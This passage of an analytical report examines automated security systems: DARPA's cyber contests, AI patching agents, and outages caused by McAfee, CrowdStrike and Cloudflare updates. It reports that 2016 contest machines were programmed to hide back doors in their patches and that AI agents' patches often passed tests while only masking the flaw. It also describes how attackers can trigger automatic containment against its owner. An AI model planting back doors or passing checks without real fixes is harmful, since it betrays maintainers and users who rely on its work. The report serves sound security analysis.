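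North Korea denied having fired. In the *Letter dated 21 August 2015 from the Permanent Representative* (2015), North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations called the attack a fabrication and said South Korea had fired 36 shells. In an attached report, the North Korean army complained that the South had fired without confirming where the supposed shell came from or where it landed.

The denial is hard to believe, given two separate bursts of fire 20 minutes apart, but the complaint was partly right. The Korea Times (2015) reported after the return fire that the South Korean military had still not found where the first round landed. The South therefore seems to have had a radar track but no crater for that round when it fired back. The shells at 4.12 p.m. made its case considerably stronger.

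South Korea waited 72 minutes after the first round to fire back, although a radar needs only seconds to calculate a position. The delay gave commanders time to choose a limited response. ROK Drop's *More Details Released About Cross-DMZ Fire Incident* quotes the Korea Herald's report that a military spokesman described the shells as "warning shots". NK News places the target only about 500 metres north of the line. The North said that 21 of the shells fell near its guard posts but reported no casualties. It put its front-line troops on a war footing and demanded that the loudspeaker broadcasts stop within 48 hours. The two governments negotiated an end to the crisis on 25 August.

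An automatic system would have had to decide at 3.52 p.m., on the evidence of one bullet. It would probably have correctly detected that a North Korean gun had fired, but it could not have determined whether the shot was an attack, a warning or an accident.

### Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use radars to find each other's guns, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with Q-36 radars for this. Both also rely heavily on small drones, which can show a crew the enemy gun before anyone fires at it. Ukrainian programs such as GIS Arta and Kropyva pass target positions to artillery units and help with the aiming calculations. This shortens the delay between finding a target and firing, but people still decide whether to fire.

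A drone could expose many of the false targets that the Q-53 radar produced at Yuma, because its camera would show no gun at the reported position. But a mobile howitzer can fire and drive away within a few minutes. If no drone is already nearby, the crew has to choose between checking the reported position and shooting while the gun is still there.

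## Can machines find and repair software flaws on their own?

A cyber reasoning system finds and repairs software flaws without human help. Unlike a gun crew, which can't call back shells fired at a false position, it can rule out most false alarms before it changes anything. It feeds the suspect input to a spare copy of the software and checks whether the copy crashes.

In a 2025 contest, seven autonomous systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, and they have since found dozens more in widely used software. Repairing flaws is harder. Some repairs stop the crash a flaw causes but leave the flaw in place or break something else, and even a good repair protects a system only after someone installs it.

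### From a crash to a patch

A program might ask for a name and set aside 20 bytes of memory for the answer. If it doesn't check the length, a longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, which holds the location of the next instruction to run. A long row of As sends the computer to a meaningless location, and the program crashes. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can make the computer run the attacker's instructions instead. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) used a flaw like this in *Mechanical Phish* to explain the system they had built.

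Fuzzing is the simplest way to find such a flaw. A program called a fuzzer repeatedly runs the software with slightly altered inputs and records any that crash it. Mechanical Phish's fuzzer kept inputs that reached a new part of the code and altered those next, so it could work towards a valid input without knowing the format in advance.

Fuzzers struggle with exact checks. If the software asks for the name only after it receives a particular four-byte code, the fuzzer has about 4.3 billion codes to try. At 1,000 tries a second, that takes up to 50 days.

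Symbolic execution can solve this check almost at once. It treats the input as an unknown, like x in algebra, and follows the program while recording the condition for taking each branch. A solver then looks for an input that meets all the conditions. But the number of paths grows very quickly, and 30 independent yes-or-no branches produce more than a billion. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) explained that Mechanical Phish combined the two methods because fuzzing handles large programs and symbolic execution handles difficult checks.

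A rival system, Mayhem, found 67 percent of its bugs by fuzzing and 33 percent by symbolic execution, according to *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018). Brumley co-founded the company that built Mayhem. The split understates the value of symbolic execution, which often reached promising code before the fuzzer found the flaw there.

Newer systems also use language models to read the source code. A model can detect that the code never checks the length of the name. It can also infer what a valid PDF or spreadsheet must contain, and write a short script that produces one with the dangerous input inside.

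A model can be wrong about a flaw, so the system looks for a proof of vulnerability, an input that reliably makes the software crash or leak data. The system then writes a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw. It rebuilds the software, runs the input again to check that it no longer causes the crash or leak, and usually runs the project's ordinary tests. If something fails, it uses the error messages to try again.

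### What a patch cost in 2016

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, the first contest between fully automatic systems. More than 100 teams entered, and seven machines reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. They competed for more than eight hours without human help, according to DARPA (2016). Each machine received the same set of network programs, protected its own copies and attacked its rivals'.

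The programs in the contest were small and ran on a specially simplified operating system with seven basic functions, compared with more than 300 in Linux. Success was therefore only modest evidence that a machine could repair a web browser.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explained the scoring, which they helped to design. In each round, a machine earned points for each program:

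score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked properly and quickly. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program that round, and 1 if any did. Evaluation started at 1 and rose by one sixth for each rival, out of six, that the machine successfully attacked.

The organisers included availability in the score because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* describes the basic method they used to compare each patched program with the original. If a set of tests took 100 seconds before the patch and 108 seconds after it, the overhead was 8 percent. In the final, machines lost no points for the first 5 percent of extra running time or memory. A machine also scored nothing for a program during the round in which it replaced that program, to imitate the disruption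 of taking a real service offline.

A patch can do more harm than the attacks it prevents. Suppose a program is in play for ten rounds and its owner doesn't attack anyone. The patch stops every attack, but the machine loses one round installing it.

| Rounds in which rivals could break in | No patch | Patch with no slowdown | Patch that cuts availability to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,710 |
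| 2 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,710 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,710 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,710 |

Even a perfect patch loses 200 points if nobody attacks. The slower patch loses 290, and it makes up that loss only if rivals would otherwise have broken in during at least three rounds.

In the final, the machines proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 programs. Price and colleagues concluded that it would have been better to wait for a successful attack before patching, and the score data support them. In *the only winning move*, a blog analysis of DARPA's records, fuzyll (2016) identified the rounds in which each program faced an attack that succeeded against at least one competitor. Counting each program in each round as one case, the totals imply that this happened in 259 of 1,422 cases. An unpatched program lost 100 points in each of those 259 cases, or 25,900 points altogether.

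A machine that replaced all 82 programs would have given up about 16,400 points in lost rounds. So even if the patches had stopped every attack, it would have gained only about 9,500 points by patching everything at the start. An average fall in availability of 3.5 percent would have erased that gain.

Waiting to be attacked is riskier outside a contest. In the contest, a machine that was successfully attacked lost 100 points a round and could recover completely by installing a patch, but a patch can't restore a hospital's lost patient records.

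### Mayhem, Rubeus and doing nothing

A machine that never patched and never attacked would have come third.

| Machine | Final score |
|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| *Doing nothing (estimate)* | *258,500* |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 247,534 |
| Jima | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 236,248 |

Third place was worth $750,000. The estimate may be slightly too high, because some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked against unpatched ones. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues made their own estimate by assuming that every successful attack would continue in all later rounds. They got 255,678, which is still third.

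Mayhem won the $2 million first prize. It tested several possible patches for each program and compared each patch's security benefit with the overhead it added. Brumley said that if a patch added more than 5 percent overhead, it might be better to keep the original, flawed program unless someone seemed to be attacking it. TechBeacon described Mayhem as the only machine built to weigh the risk of patching against performance.

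This caution probably helped, though the scores don't separate its effect from that of Mayhem's attacks. After 40 rounds, Mayhem was 11,927 points ahead of where it would have been by doing nothing. After all 96, it was 11,542 ahead, so it did slightly worse over the last 56 rounds than if it had done nothing in them.

Mayhem probably didn't go quiet deliberately, although TechBeacon suggested it might have done so after calculating that further action was too risky. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues called the episode a "dramatic failure", and fuzyll explained that data was taking too long to reach the machine. Mayhem kept its early lead largely because the rules were so favourable to inactive machines.

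Rubeus started well, scoring more than 3,000 points in each of rounds 12 to 17. In rounds 26 to 29, it scored only 4,786 points in total, 6,314 fewer than the 11,100 it would have earned by doing nothing. That shortfall was more than twice the 2,693 points by which it missed third place. TechBeacon attributed Rubeus's fall to fourth place to a patch that damaged the performance of the system it was protecting.

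Mechanical Phish also lost points by patching. It broke into 15 programs, more than any other machine, but its builders had set it to install every acceptable patch as soon as it was ready. They later calculated that the same attacks without any patches would have earned 267,065 points and second place. If the machine had patched only the programs it could break into itself, on the assumption that rivals had probably found the same flaws, it would have scored 271,506 and won. The team admitted that the best strategy was much easier to see afterwards, since nobody had known how many programs would come under attack.

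Mayhem then competed against human teams at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. It finished last of 15, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, although it was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days.

### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

DARPA's next contest planted realistic flaws in real open-source software, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and allowed teams to use language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the organisers chose seven finalists from 42 teams. In August 2025 the finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

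DARPA published two sets of percentages for the flaws found and patched in the final. Carney, the contest's manager, gave the total number of planted flaws as 70 in his slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The organisers later corrected the total to 63, which raised the percentages because the numbers found and patched stayed the same.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as first announced | Final, corrected |
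|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

Teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge patched 68 percent of all the planted flaws and 80 percent of those they found. The corrected announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), in one place wrongly gives 68 percent as the share of "identified" flaws that were patched.

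All these figures combine results from seven systems. A flaw counted as found if any of them found it, so anyone running a single system should expect a lower rate.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, six in software written in C and 12 in Java. The teams patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of those in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, of which the teams patched 12.

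DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, but repairing a flaw cost much more. In Carney's slides, a proof, a patch, a correct judgement of somebody else's flaw report, and a bundle linking these each counted as a separate success. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, which at $152 each implies roughly 2,360 successes. There were fewer than 100 different flaws, so many of the successes must have involved the same flaws. Dividing the total by the 54 flaws that DARPA said the teams had patched gives about $6,600 per flaw.

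That may still be good value. DARPA pointed out that companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw. But $6,600 is within this range, while $152 makes the systems look cheaper than almost any human researcher.

### What separated the finalists

Zhang and colleagues examined the finalists' code and the contest's records, and concluded that stability and accuracy decided the result. (One of them, Taesoo Kim, belonged to the winning team.)

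| Team | Score | Patch accuracy | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 83.8% | Failed on one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 79.2% | No activity after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | 31.7% | No activity after the fourth phase; many wrong submissions |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 23.3% | Bursts of invalid patches |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 100% | Configuration error |
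| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | Not stated | Bug in the software that submitted patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | Not stated | Crashed when it ran out of resources |

Team Atlanta's and Shellphish's systems both combined many methods, but Shellphish's, which had 53 components, came fifth. The biggest difference was that Team Atlanta's kept working, and it gained most of its lead in the later phases, after its closest competitors had stopped. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed.

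Many of the tasks were not especially difficult. Under laboratory conditions, an ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a system that applied basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

The finalists still found 22 planted flaws, mostly in Java, that the fuzzer had missed, and Zhang and colleagues gave language models most of the credit. Some of these flaws lay behind compressed data or complicated file formats, which the fuzzer's random changes almost never get right. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system also had a specific recent software change to examine, so it had much less code to search.

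Some misses had mundane causes. Wireshark takes up so much space when prepared for testing that it filled some systems' disks. In another project, one flaw caused a crash only on the second run. Several systems tested each proof just once to rule out false alarms, so they threw away a valid proof.

The organisers tested whether the systems could recognise false alarms by sending the teams 13 flaw reports, five of which were wrong. The system built by 42-b3yond-6ug classified ten of them correctly, and Shellphish's classified nine. These two relied mainly on a language model to assess the reports. Trail of Bits' system accepted a report only if it matched a proof, so its answers were reliable, but it gave only one. Matching could also fail, as when Team Atlanta's system wrongly matched two of the false reports to proofs of other flaws.

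The contest punished mistakes quite lightly. If r is the share of a team's submissions that were correct, the organisers multiplied its score on each challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team that was right 90 percent of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6 percent. The organisers wanted to encourage experiments, but the rule also made doubtful work worth submitting. Theori did this most aggressively and lost 16.3 points, which dropped it from second place to third. A volunteer who had to read all those submissions would probably have stopped.

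### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

A patch can pass every automatic test without repairing the flaw properly. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues gave two coding agents the 63 planted flaws, each with a proof. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent designed for security patches. Neither was a finalist, and both used a language model from February 2025.

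Claude Code produced patches that passed all the automatic checks for 53 flaws. Two people reviewed the patches and found that those for 20 of the flaws, or 38 percent, were wrong. For MultiRetrieval the figure was 26 of 57, or 46 percent.

Some of these patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, agents often stopped an endless loop by adding a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. Other patches changed what the software did. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, an error the library's own tests didn't check for. Another introduced a memory leak.

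The finalists' patches were also wrong in these ways, though mostly less often. The accuracy figures in the table above also count duplicates and patches that failed outright, so they don't measure this problem directly. Shellphish scored 100 percent on a fairly small number of patches, which it filtered strictly and then tested with a fuzzer for five minutes each. The more accurate systems generally ran extra checks of this kind, such as testing a patch against several proofs of the same flaw.

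Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a test can only catch the errors it covers, so even with better models someone still has to understand the change, which takes time. Checking the two agents' patches by hand took two person-weeks, while their language models cost $341 in total.

### Flaws in software that people use

After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. When this work ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw.

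These results are better evidence of usefulness than the contest, because nobody had planted the flaws. The miss rate is unknown, however, because nobody knows how many flaws remain in Linux. The teams also had to change their systems to produce reports that project maintainers could read, whereas the contest's scoring software had accepted raw data.

Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that AI could now finish in hours a security assessment that used to take several people six months. He has an interest in saying so because Theori sells its system, but the list of projects in which the system has found flaws makes his claim fairly believable.

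The most publicised system has been Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability but, through a programme called Project Glasswing, let selected organisations use it to secure their own software. This head start helps defenders only if they can repair the flaws they find before attackers get a similar model.

The announcement of Mythos alarmed many businesses, but the former DARPA finalists were less impressed. Nighswander said they had been living in that world "for a while now". Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits warned that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 running Claude on a large program and learn little. Both work for firms with competing tools, but Brunson's point about cost is reasonable because a company can't know in advance how many flaws a search will find.

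### The work left for maintainers

A machine that finds flaws easily can create far more work than a software project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, can do. Brumley described an earlier study in which Mayhem examined 37,391 programs for about five minutes each. It produced 2.6 million crashes, caused by 13,875 different bugs, and generated 250 attacks that could take control of a program. Without automatic sorting, someone would have had to read about 190 crash reports for every bug and more than 10,000 for every attack.

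Wrong patches add to maintainers' work. At Team Atlanta's accuracy in the final, a maintainer would have read about 1.2 patches for each correct one, compared with 3.2 at Theori's and 4.3 at All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain's. These numbers include duplicates, which also take time to recognise.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams gained points for correctly bundling a proof, a patch and a report about the same flaw. They lost points if any link in the bundle was wrong, because a wrong link would waste a developer's time. Of the 99 bundles submitted, 91 were correct. Seven of the other eight failed because of bad patches, and one because it linked items that didn't belong together.

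A reproducible proof of a flaw probably helps maintainers most, because they can run it themselves and see the crash. Even with this proof, they still need time to judge how serious the flaw is and whether the suggested patch will upset other users.

### The race between patch and attack

Finding flaws earlier can greatly help defenders. In 2016, DARPA cited an estimate that flaws lasted ten months on average before somebody found and patched them. The Heartbleed flaw, which exposed about half a million secure web servers, lasted almost two and a half years.

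Once a patch for open-source software is public, though, attackers can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong. They then have until each user installs the patch. Suppose a tenth of the remaining unpatched sites install it each day:

| Time attackers need to build an attack | Sites still exposed |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 90% |
| 7 days | 48% |
| 30 days | 4% |

If AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from a month to a day, the share of exposed sites rises more than twentyfold. Writing the patch in 45 minutes doesn't change this, because the delay is in installing it. Writing patches faster helps more when attackers already know about the flaw or news of it gets out before the patch is ready.

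### Who approves and installs a patch

In the 2016 final, the machines chose which patches to deploy without human approval. DARPA's infrastructure installed them, and a bad patch could only lower a machine's score. In 2025 the systems submitted patches on their own, but only to the organisers' tests. Reports of the real flaws they found went to the projects' maintainers.

Outside the contests, the software's maintainers normally decide whether to accept a patch, and then whoever runs the software decides whether to install the new version. Many phones and browsers install updates automatically, but only after the supplier has approved them. Cybersecurity Dive's account of the finalists' later work includes no case of a system installing its own patch in a working hospital or power station.

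A good reason to keep the first approval is that a patched program could pass its tests and still contain a deliberate back door. Several teams in 2016 programmed their machines to hide back doors in their patches so that they could break into any rival that copied one, though no rival fell for it.

The second approval is often the slower one. Operators of critical infrastructure run old or heavily customised equipment, which makes a patch hard to test, and they can't patch some of it at all. Carney said much of his discussion with them was about the systems' ability to check that a patch works. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of these operators. According to Nighswander, some operators didn't understand how the technology would fit their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others wanted it but couldn't get permission. Until operators install a patch,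 they have to rely on other protection, such as software that automatically blocks suspicious traffic or quarantines a computer.

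## What happens when automatic defences act on live computer networks?

Most actions that automatic defences take on a live network are small and easy to reverse. The biggest failures have come from faulty updates. Attackers change their methods quickly, so security companies send new instructions to huge numbers of computers at once, and any mistake in those instructions reaches all of them just as quickly.

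### Four ways to stop an attack

| Action | Typical trigger | How staff undo it | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic | Data of a kind, or from an address, linked to an attack | Remove the rule | Anything else that uses the same kind of traffic |
| Quarantine a file | The file matches the pattern of a known virus | Restore the file | Any program that needs the file |
| Disable an account | Signs that an intruder is using it | Re-enable it | The owner's work |
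| Isolate a computer | Signs that an intruder is running programs on it | Release it, or wait for a time limit | Everything the computer does over the network |

Blocking traffic is the crudest of these defences. In August 2003, while a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) was spreading, the network equipment maker Cisco (2003) told customers which kinds of traffic to block. It warned that blocking one kind could stop internet phones from starting, because the phones used it to load their software, even though the worm couldn't infect them.

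Antivirus software may quarantine a file after a single pattern match, but more drastic actions usually need more evidence. Microsoft's security product Defender has a feature called automatic attack disruption, which combines alerts from email, accounts and computers into one incident. It works out which accounts and machines the attacker controls, then disables or isolates them. An isolated computer keeps its connection to Defender, so staff can investigate it remotely. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff can then release the computer or re-enable the account from the same screen.

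All of these remedies assume that somebody still has a working account and that the computer can still receive commands.

### The worm that installed patches

The worm in Cisco's warning was Welchia, also called Nachi. An unknown author wrote it to remove another worm, Blaster, from computers without asking their owners. According to ITWeb's *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm to level four threat* (2003), Welchia deleted Blaster's program file, tried to download and install the Microsoft patch for the flaw that Blaster used, and restarted the computer.

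Welchia looked for computers to enter by sending a short "ping" message to one address after another and waiting for replies. The pings from many infected machines overloaded routers and swamped whole networks. Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand, the Associated Press reported in *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations*.

Welchia nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs on the US Navy and Marine Corps network, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). That affected about half of the network's 96,815 users. Weaver's *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003) repeats a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable, and calls the episode "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. The network's antivirus software already recognised Blaster and had kept it out, so Welchia had no infection to remove.

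The Navy could have kept Welchia out by installing a month-old Microsoft patch. It was still testing the patch because earlier ones had caused trouble, and was about to install it when the worm arrived. An antivirus update that recognised Welchia came out on the Monday night, and the Navy had contained the worm by Wednesday morning. In *Navy investigates NMCI's Welchia outbreak* (French, 2003), a Navy official said that being able to send the update to every workstation had contained the worm "very quickly". A spokesman for the network's contractor said the worm's traffic had made the update hard to deliver, according to Information Security News.

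People also caused some of the disruption while trying to limit it. In September 2003 the Welchia worm got into the US State Department's unclassified network, and staff cut the links between Washington and the embassies. Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* (2003) reported that this stopped background checks on visa applicants for nine hours. A spokeswoman told IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* that Welchia had never infected the visa screening system.

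Welchia was programmed to delete itself, but only when a computer restarted in the new year, more than four months after the worm's release. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, estimated that owners had cleaned only 20 to 30 percent of the infected machines by January 2004. Traffic returned to normal because the worm deleted itself.

### The antivirus update that removed part of Windows

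On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update meant to catch a virus called Wecorl.a. On computers running one version of Windows XP, the update also wrongly identified svchost.exe, a core Windows file, as the virus. The antivirus software quarantined the file, and the computers then lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly.

The damage depended on which file the software quarantined. An earlier faulty McAfee update had quarantined ordinary programs such as Excel, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee 4715 DAT False Positive Deletion Reports Follow-up* includes one user's report that it had removed 3,700 files from over 100 PCs. Losing Excel was a nuisance, but it did not stop Windows from running.

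About a third of hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumas, according to Deccan Herald's *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk*. Reed's (2010) *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System* reported that day that nearly a third of the computers at the university's health system and medical school went down.

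McAfee never published how many computers were affected, but it said the update had hit less than half of 1 percent of its business customers. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions guesses of up to 300,000 computers and gives McAfee's figure of 60 million business users. The 300,000 may simply be half of 1 percent of 60 million. If so, it is a poor estimate, because McAfee's percentage counted customers, and a single customer could own many computers. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* reports that one multinational company had 50,000 PCs stuck restarting.

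A technician had to visit each computer, and one estimate put the work at 30 minutes per machine. For 300,000 computers, that would be 150,000 hours. McAfee released a repair tool two days later, on the Friday, but BetaNews' *One very false positive* noted that computers without the file couldn't get online to download it.

A McAfee spokesman said at first that the update had passed quality testing, as eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* reported. According to a customer's notes in *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), a McAfee engineer later explained that a colleague had changed the test computers to match those of a government customer and nobody had changed them back, so the tests didn't reveal what the update did to the ordinary version of Windows XP. The engineer also admitted that McAfee needed hours to withdraw an update once it had copied it to many servers.

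### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's failure was much larger and did not involve a decision about a threat. The company's Falcon software runs in the core of Windows so that it can monitor the whole system and stop malicious programs early. It receives frequent small files that describe suspicious patterns of behaviour. On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

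CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to the definition for one kind of pattern, which listed 21 pieces of information to compare when the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. This caused no harm for months because every pattern accepted any value in the 21st place, so the software never tried to read it. The new file required a specific value there, which made the software read past the end of its list into memory it was not permitted to use. This error would have closed an ordinary program, but the software ran in the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed.

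CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the error. Its automatic tests accepted any value in the 21st place, and the program that checked new files relied on the definition, which wrongly specified 21 values. Four earlier updates of the same kind had worked. After the failure, CrowdStrike added a check on the length of the list and tested this part of the software by fuzzing.

According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't fix the others, many of which needed manual repair. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques three days later. More than 97 percent of its Windows installations were online by 24 July, and about 99 percent by 29 July.

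Those percentages overstate the share of crashed computers that had recovered, because they include computers that never crashed. If a fifth of the Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software had crashed, for example, 97 percent online would mean that about 85 percent of the crashed ones were back. The 99 percent figure is stronger evidence that the recovery was nearly complete, since the number online normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week.

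### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its filters scores every request on how likely it is to come from a person rather than a bot. The filter relies on a file listing the characteristics its machine-learning model uses, and Cloudflare replaces this file across its network every five minutes.

On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that built the file began to return duplicate entries, Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day. The file normally listed about 60 characteristics, and the software had room for 200. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but also that the bad version had more than 200 entries, which is more than triple the usual number.

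The bad file affected websites differently depending on which version of Cloudflare's traffic software they used. The newer version crashed, and visitors got an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marks it as a bot. Websites that had told Cloudflare to block bots therefore turned away large numbers of real people.

Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. The database change was reaching its machines gradually, so some of the five-minute files were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence. An automatic test detected the trouble by 11.31 (UTC), but engineers didn't stop the bad files until 14.24. They restored an old file by 14.30, and everything was working again by 17.06. Cloudflare called it the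 company's worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, less than three weeks later, according to ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company.

### Fast updates and slow repairs

| Incident | What went wrong | Known scale | Time to stop the cause | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia, 2003 | The worm's search for computers flooded networks | 50,000 Navy PCs, among others | Over four months | Days on the Navy network |
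| McAfee, 2010 | Wrong decision about a file | Unknown, at least 50,000 PCs | Hours | Days |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Software defect | 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes | About ten days |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Software defect, which also caused wrong decisions | Most of Cloudflare's core traffic | About three hours | Under six hours |

Cloudflare took longer than CrowdStrike to stop the cause of its outage, but it recovered far sooner because it owned the failed machines and could restart them itself. CrowdStrike and McAfee had disabled their customers' computers, including the connections needed to receive a fix.

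A better classifier might have prevented McAfee's failure but not CrowdStrike's, which called for ordinary software testing. Sending updates out in stages limits the damage from both kinds of failure. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1 percent of computers, planned to wait two hours before sending it to the rest, and still withdrawn it after 78 minutes, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company already released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Neither precaution applied to the small pattern files until after the crash.

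Staging means that most customers wait longer for protection. Two hours is far too long against a worm like Slammer, which infected most vulnerable machines in ten minutes, and the Navy's caution over the patch in 2003 did it harm. The July 2024 file, however, was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques, and hardly anyone would have been harmed by getting it a few hours later. Companies can reasonably reserve instant delivery for attacks that are already spreading.

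McAfee's customers heard a cruder version of the same advice, which was to delay each update and let others run into any faults first. Jason asked what would happen if everybody delayed. In that case, nobody would find a fault until everyone installed the update later. Staging by the supplier avoids this problem because the supplier chooses who gets the update first and monitors what happens to them.

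### How often is automatic containment right?

The successes are harder to measure because the security companies publish most of the figures themselves. Microsoft says it keeps its containment actions at 99 percent precision or better, meaning at least 99 of every 100 detections that trigger them are real attacks. It first tests new detectors in an audit mode, where they only record what they would have done, and then releases them gradually.

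The 99 percent figure refers to detections, and trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, a practitioner's blog post, warns against reading it as the false-alarm rate of the whole system. The figure also doesn't measure missed attacks. Precision depends on how common real attacks are, so it will differ between customers. If Defender stops every attack on two companies but wrongly isolates one computer a year at each, its precision is 99 percent at a company that suffers 99 attacks a year and 50 percent at a company that suffers one. One wrong isolation a year is a small problem for the second company, but it shouldn't assume that each new isolation is almost certainly justified.

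Microsoft has published a detailed account of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. A user opened a malicious file that ran a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more malicious code. Two detectors in Microsoft's Defender software raised alerts in the same second. Defender took 102 seconds to combine the evidence and decide to isolate the computer, which was offline 26 seconds later. In CrowdStrike's 2024 figures, the average intruder took 48 minutes to reach a second computer and the fastest took 51 seconds, so a 128-second response would beat the average intruder but not the fastest.

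The response time was measured from the first detection, though, which may have come well after the attack began. In Microsoft's timeline, the file was opened between 8.30 and 9.22, but a list further down the same page gives the time as about 9.23, when the alerts came. If the earliest time is right, the intruder had nearly an hour before the first alerts. Defender recorded no attempt to reach other computers before or after the isolation, so the case is good evidence that Defender acted quickly but weaker evidence that it prevented a wider attack.

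Microsoft's figures for a newer tool show why the company demands so much evidence before acting automatically. The Dynamic Threat Detection Agent uses a language model to look for attacks that other detectors missed, and raises alerts for people to examine. Over 120 days, 80.1 percent of 1,088 graded alerts from 208 organisations were correct, according to Security Point Break (2026). An analyst can tolerate one false alarm in five, especially when the other alerts reveal attacks that nobody else had noticed. But if the agent isolated a computer after each alert, one isolation in five would be a mistake. It would also be fairly slow, taking a median of 28 minutes per incident.

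Waiting for a person can also do harm. *To Be XOR Not to Be*, by the security company Darktrace, describes a customer that had set the company's software to ask for human approval. An attack came in the early hours of the morning, when probably nobody was there to approve the response, and the infection succeeded. Darktrace says the automatic setting would have prevented it entirely. That is plausible, but Darktrace sells the software and chose the example, and it would have had no reason to publicise a case in which the automatic setting cut off a harmless server.

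Outside tests could settle some of this. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Defender had blocked every stage of the attacks in a test by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, without blocking harmless activity. MITRE designs the attacks but leaves companies to interpret their results, so this claim is Microsoft's own. A short staged attack also includes very little of the unusual but harmless behaviour that causes false alarms in a real company, such as an engineer logging in from a hotel at 3 a.m. The most useful figure would be the number of mistaken isolations per thousand computers per year, counted by someone who doesn't sell the product.

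### Turning a defence against its owner

An attacker who can't break through a defence may still be able to do harm by triggering it. An old example is the rule that locks an account after several wrong passwords. It stops people from guessing passwords, but it also lets anyone who knows a username lock out its owner.

The same trick is more powerful against automatic containment. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes how an intruder could deliberately behave like an obvious attacker while using many accounts. The defence would then disable those accounts, and the business would lose access to its own systems. Enriquez tried this on Defender in a test network with 18 users, according to an article on longform.social.

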